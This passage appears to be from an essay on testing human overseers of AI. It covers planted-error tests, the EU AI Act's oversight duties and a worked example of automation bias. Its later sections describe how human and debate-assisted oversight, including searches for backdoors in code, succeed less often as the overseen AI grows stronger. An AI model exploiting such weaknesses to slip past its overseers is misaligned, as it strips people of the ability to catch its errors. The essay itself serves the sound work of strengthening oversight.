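A test for reviewers should also measure how well they correct an AI's errors. A radiologist who reads scans well may still accept bad advice, so the test should include AI readings with planted errors that she has to correct without a second AI. Supervised tests take time away from work, and they don't work if people cram for them and then stop practising.

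### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design the high-risk AI systems they supply so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring.

The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system safely. The Act specifically requires the system to enable them to remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

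Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or requires a test with planted errors. A company might therefore meet the requirements on paper without knowing whether its overseers catch any errors.

Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough. Jain and colleagues repeatedly warned their raters that the AI's information could be misleading and its verdict wrong, but the raters still relied on the AI too much when they saw its reasoning and verdict together. The law allows companies to use stronger measures, such as hiding the verdict until the overseer has recorded her own.

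The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for high-risk systems. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Companies could use the extra time to find out how many errors their overseers catch.

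### Which conditions weaken as models improve

Judging first loses much of its value once the AI is far more accurate than the reviewer. Suppose she answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 per cent right, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's:

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where they disagree | 340 | 304 |
| Disagreements where the AI is wrong | 70 | 7 |

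When a reviewer disagrees with the weaker AI, the AI is wrong about one time in five, compared with about one in 43 for the better AI. She would have to investigate 304 disagreements with the better AI to find 7 errors, and may reasonably start to assume that the mistake is hers.

Practising without AI still builds skill, but it sacrifices more output as the AI improves, and the AI's remaining errors may be too subtle for even a well-practised person to catch. People can keep learning from hints, perhaps better than before, but they have more reason to skip the hints and take the full answer when it is almost always right.

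Planted errors will still keep reviewers alert and show how many errors of a known kind they catch, but realistic ones will get harder to make. If people can't recognise a very capable AI's mistakes, they can't easily imitate them either, and would need another AI to do it.

The effect of AI help on oversight is harder to predict because the helper improves along with the AI it checks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games, including a debate and a search for backdoors in code. Oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system got stronger. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but its success rate fell too. A stronger helper may therefore slow the decline in oversight without stopping it, especially if a person still has to decide whom to believe.

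Machine checks don't weaken in this way, and better models make proofs easier to produce. The difficulty of stating the right requirement depends mainly on how complicated the goal is, but goals may become more complicated as people give AI larger jobs.

Tests taken without AI are still a good way to measure what a person can do alone. But a reviewer who passed a test built on last year's planted errors may miss the errors this year's model makes, so the planted errors have to be updated whenever the model changes.
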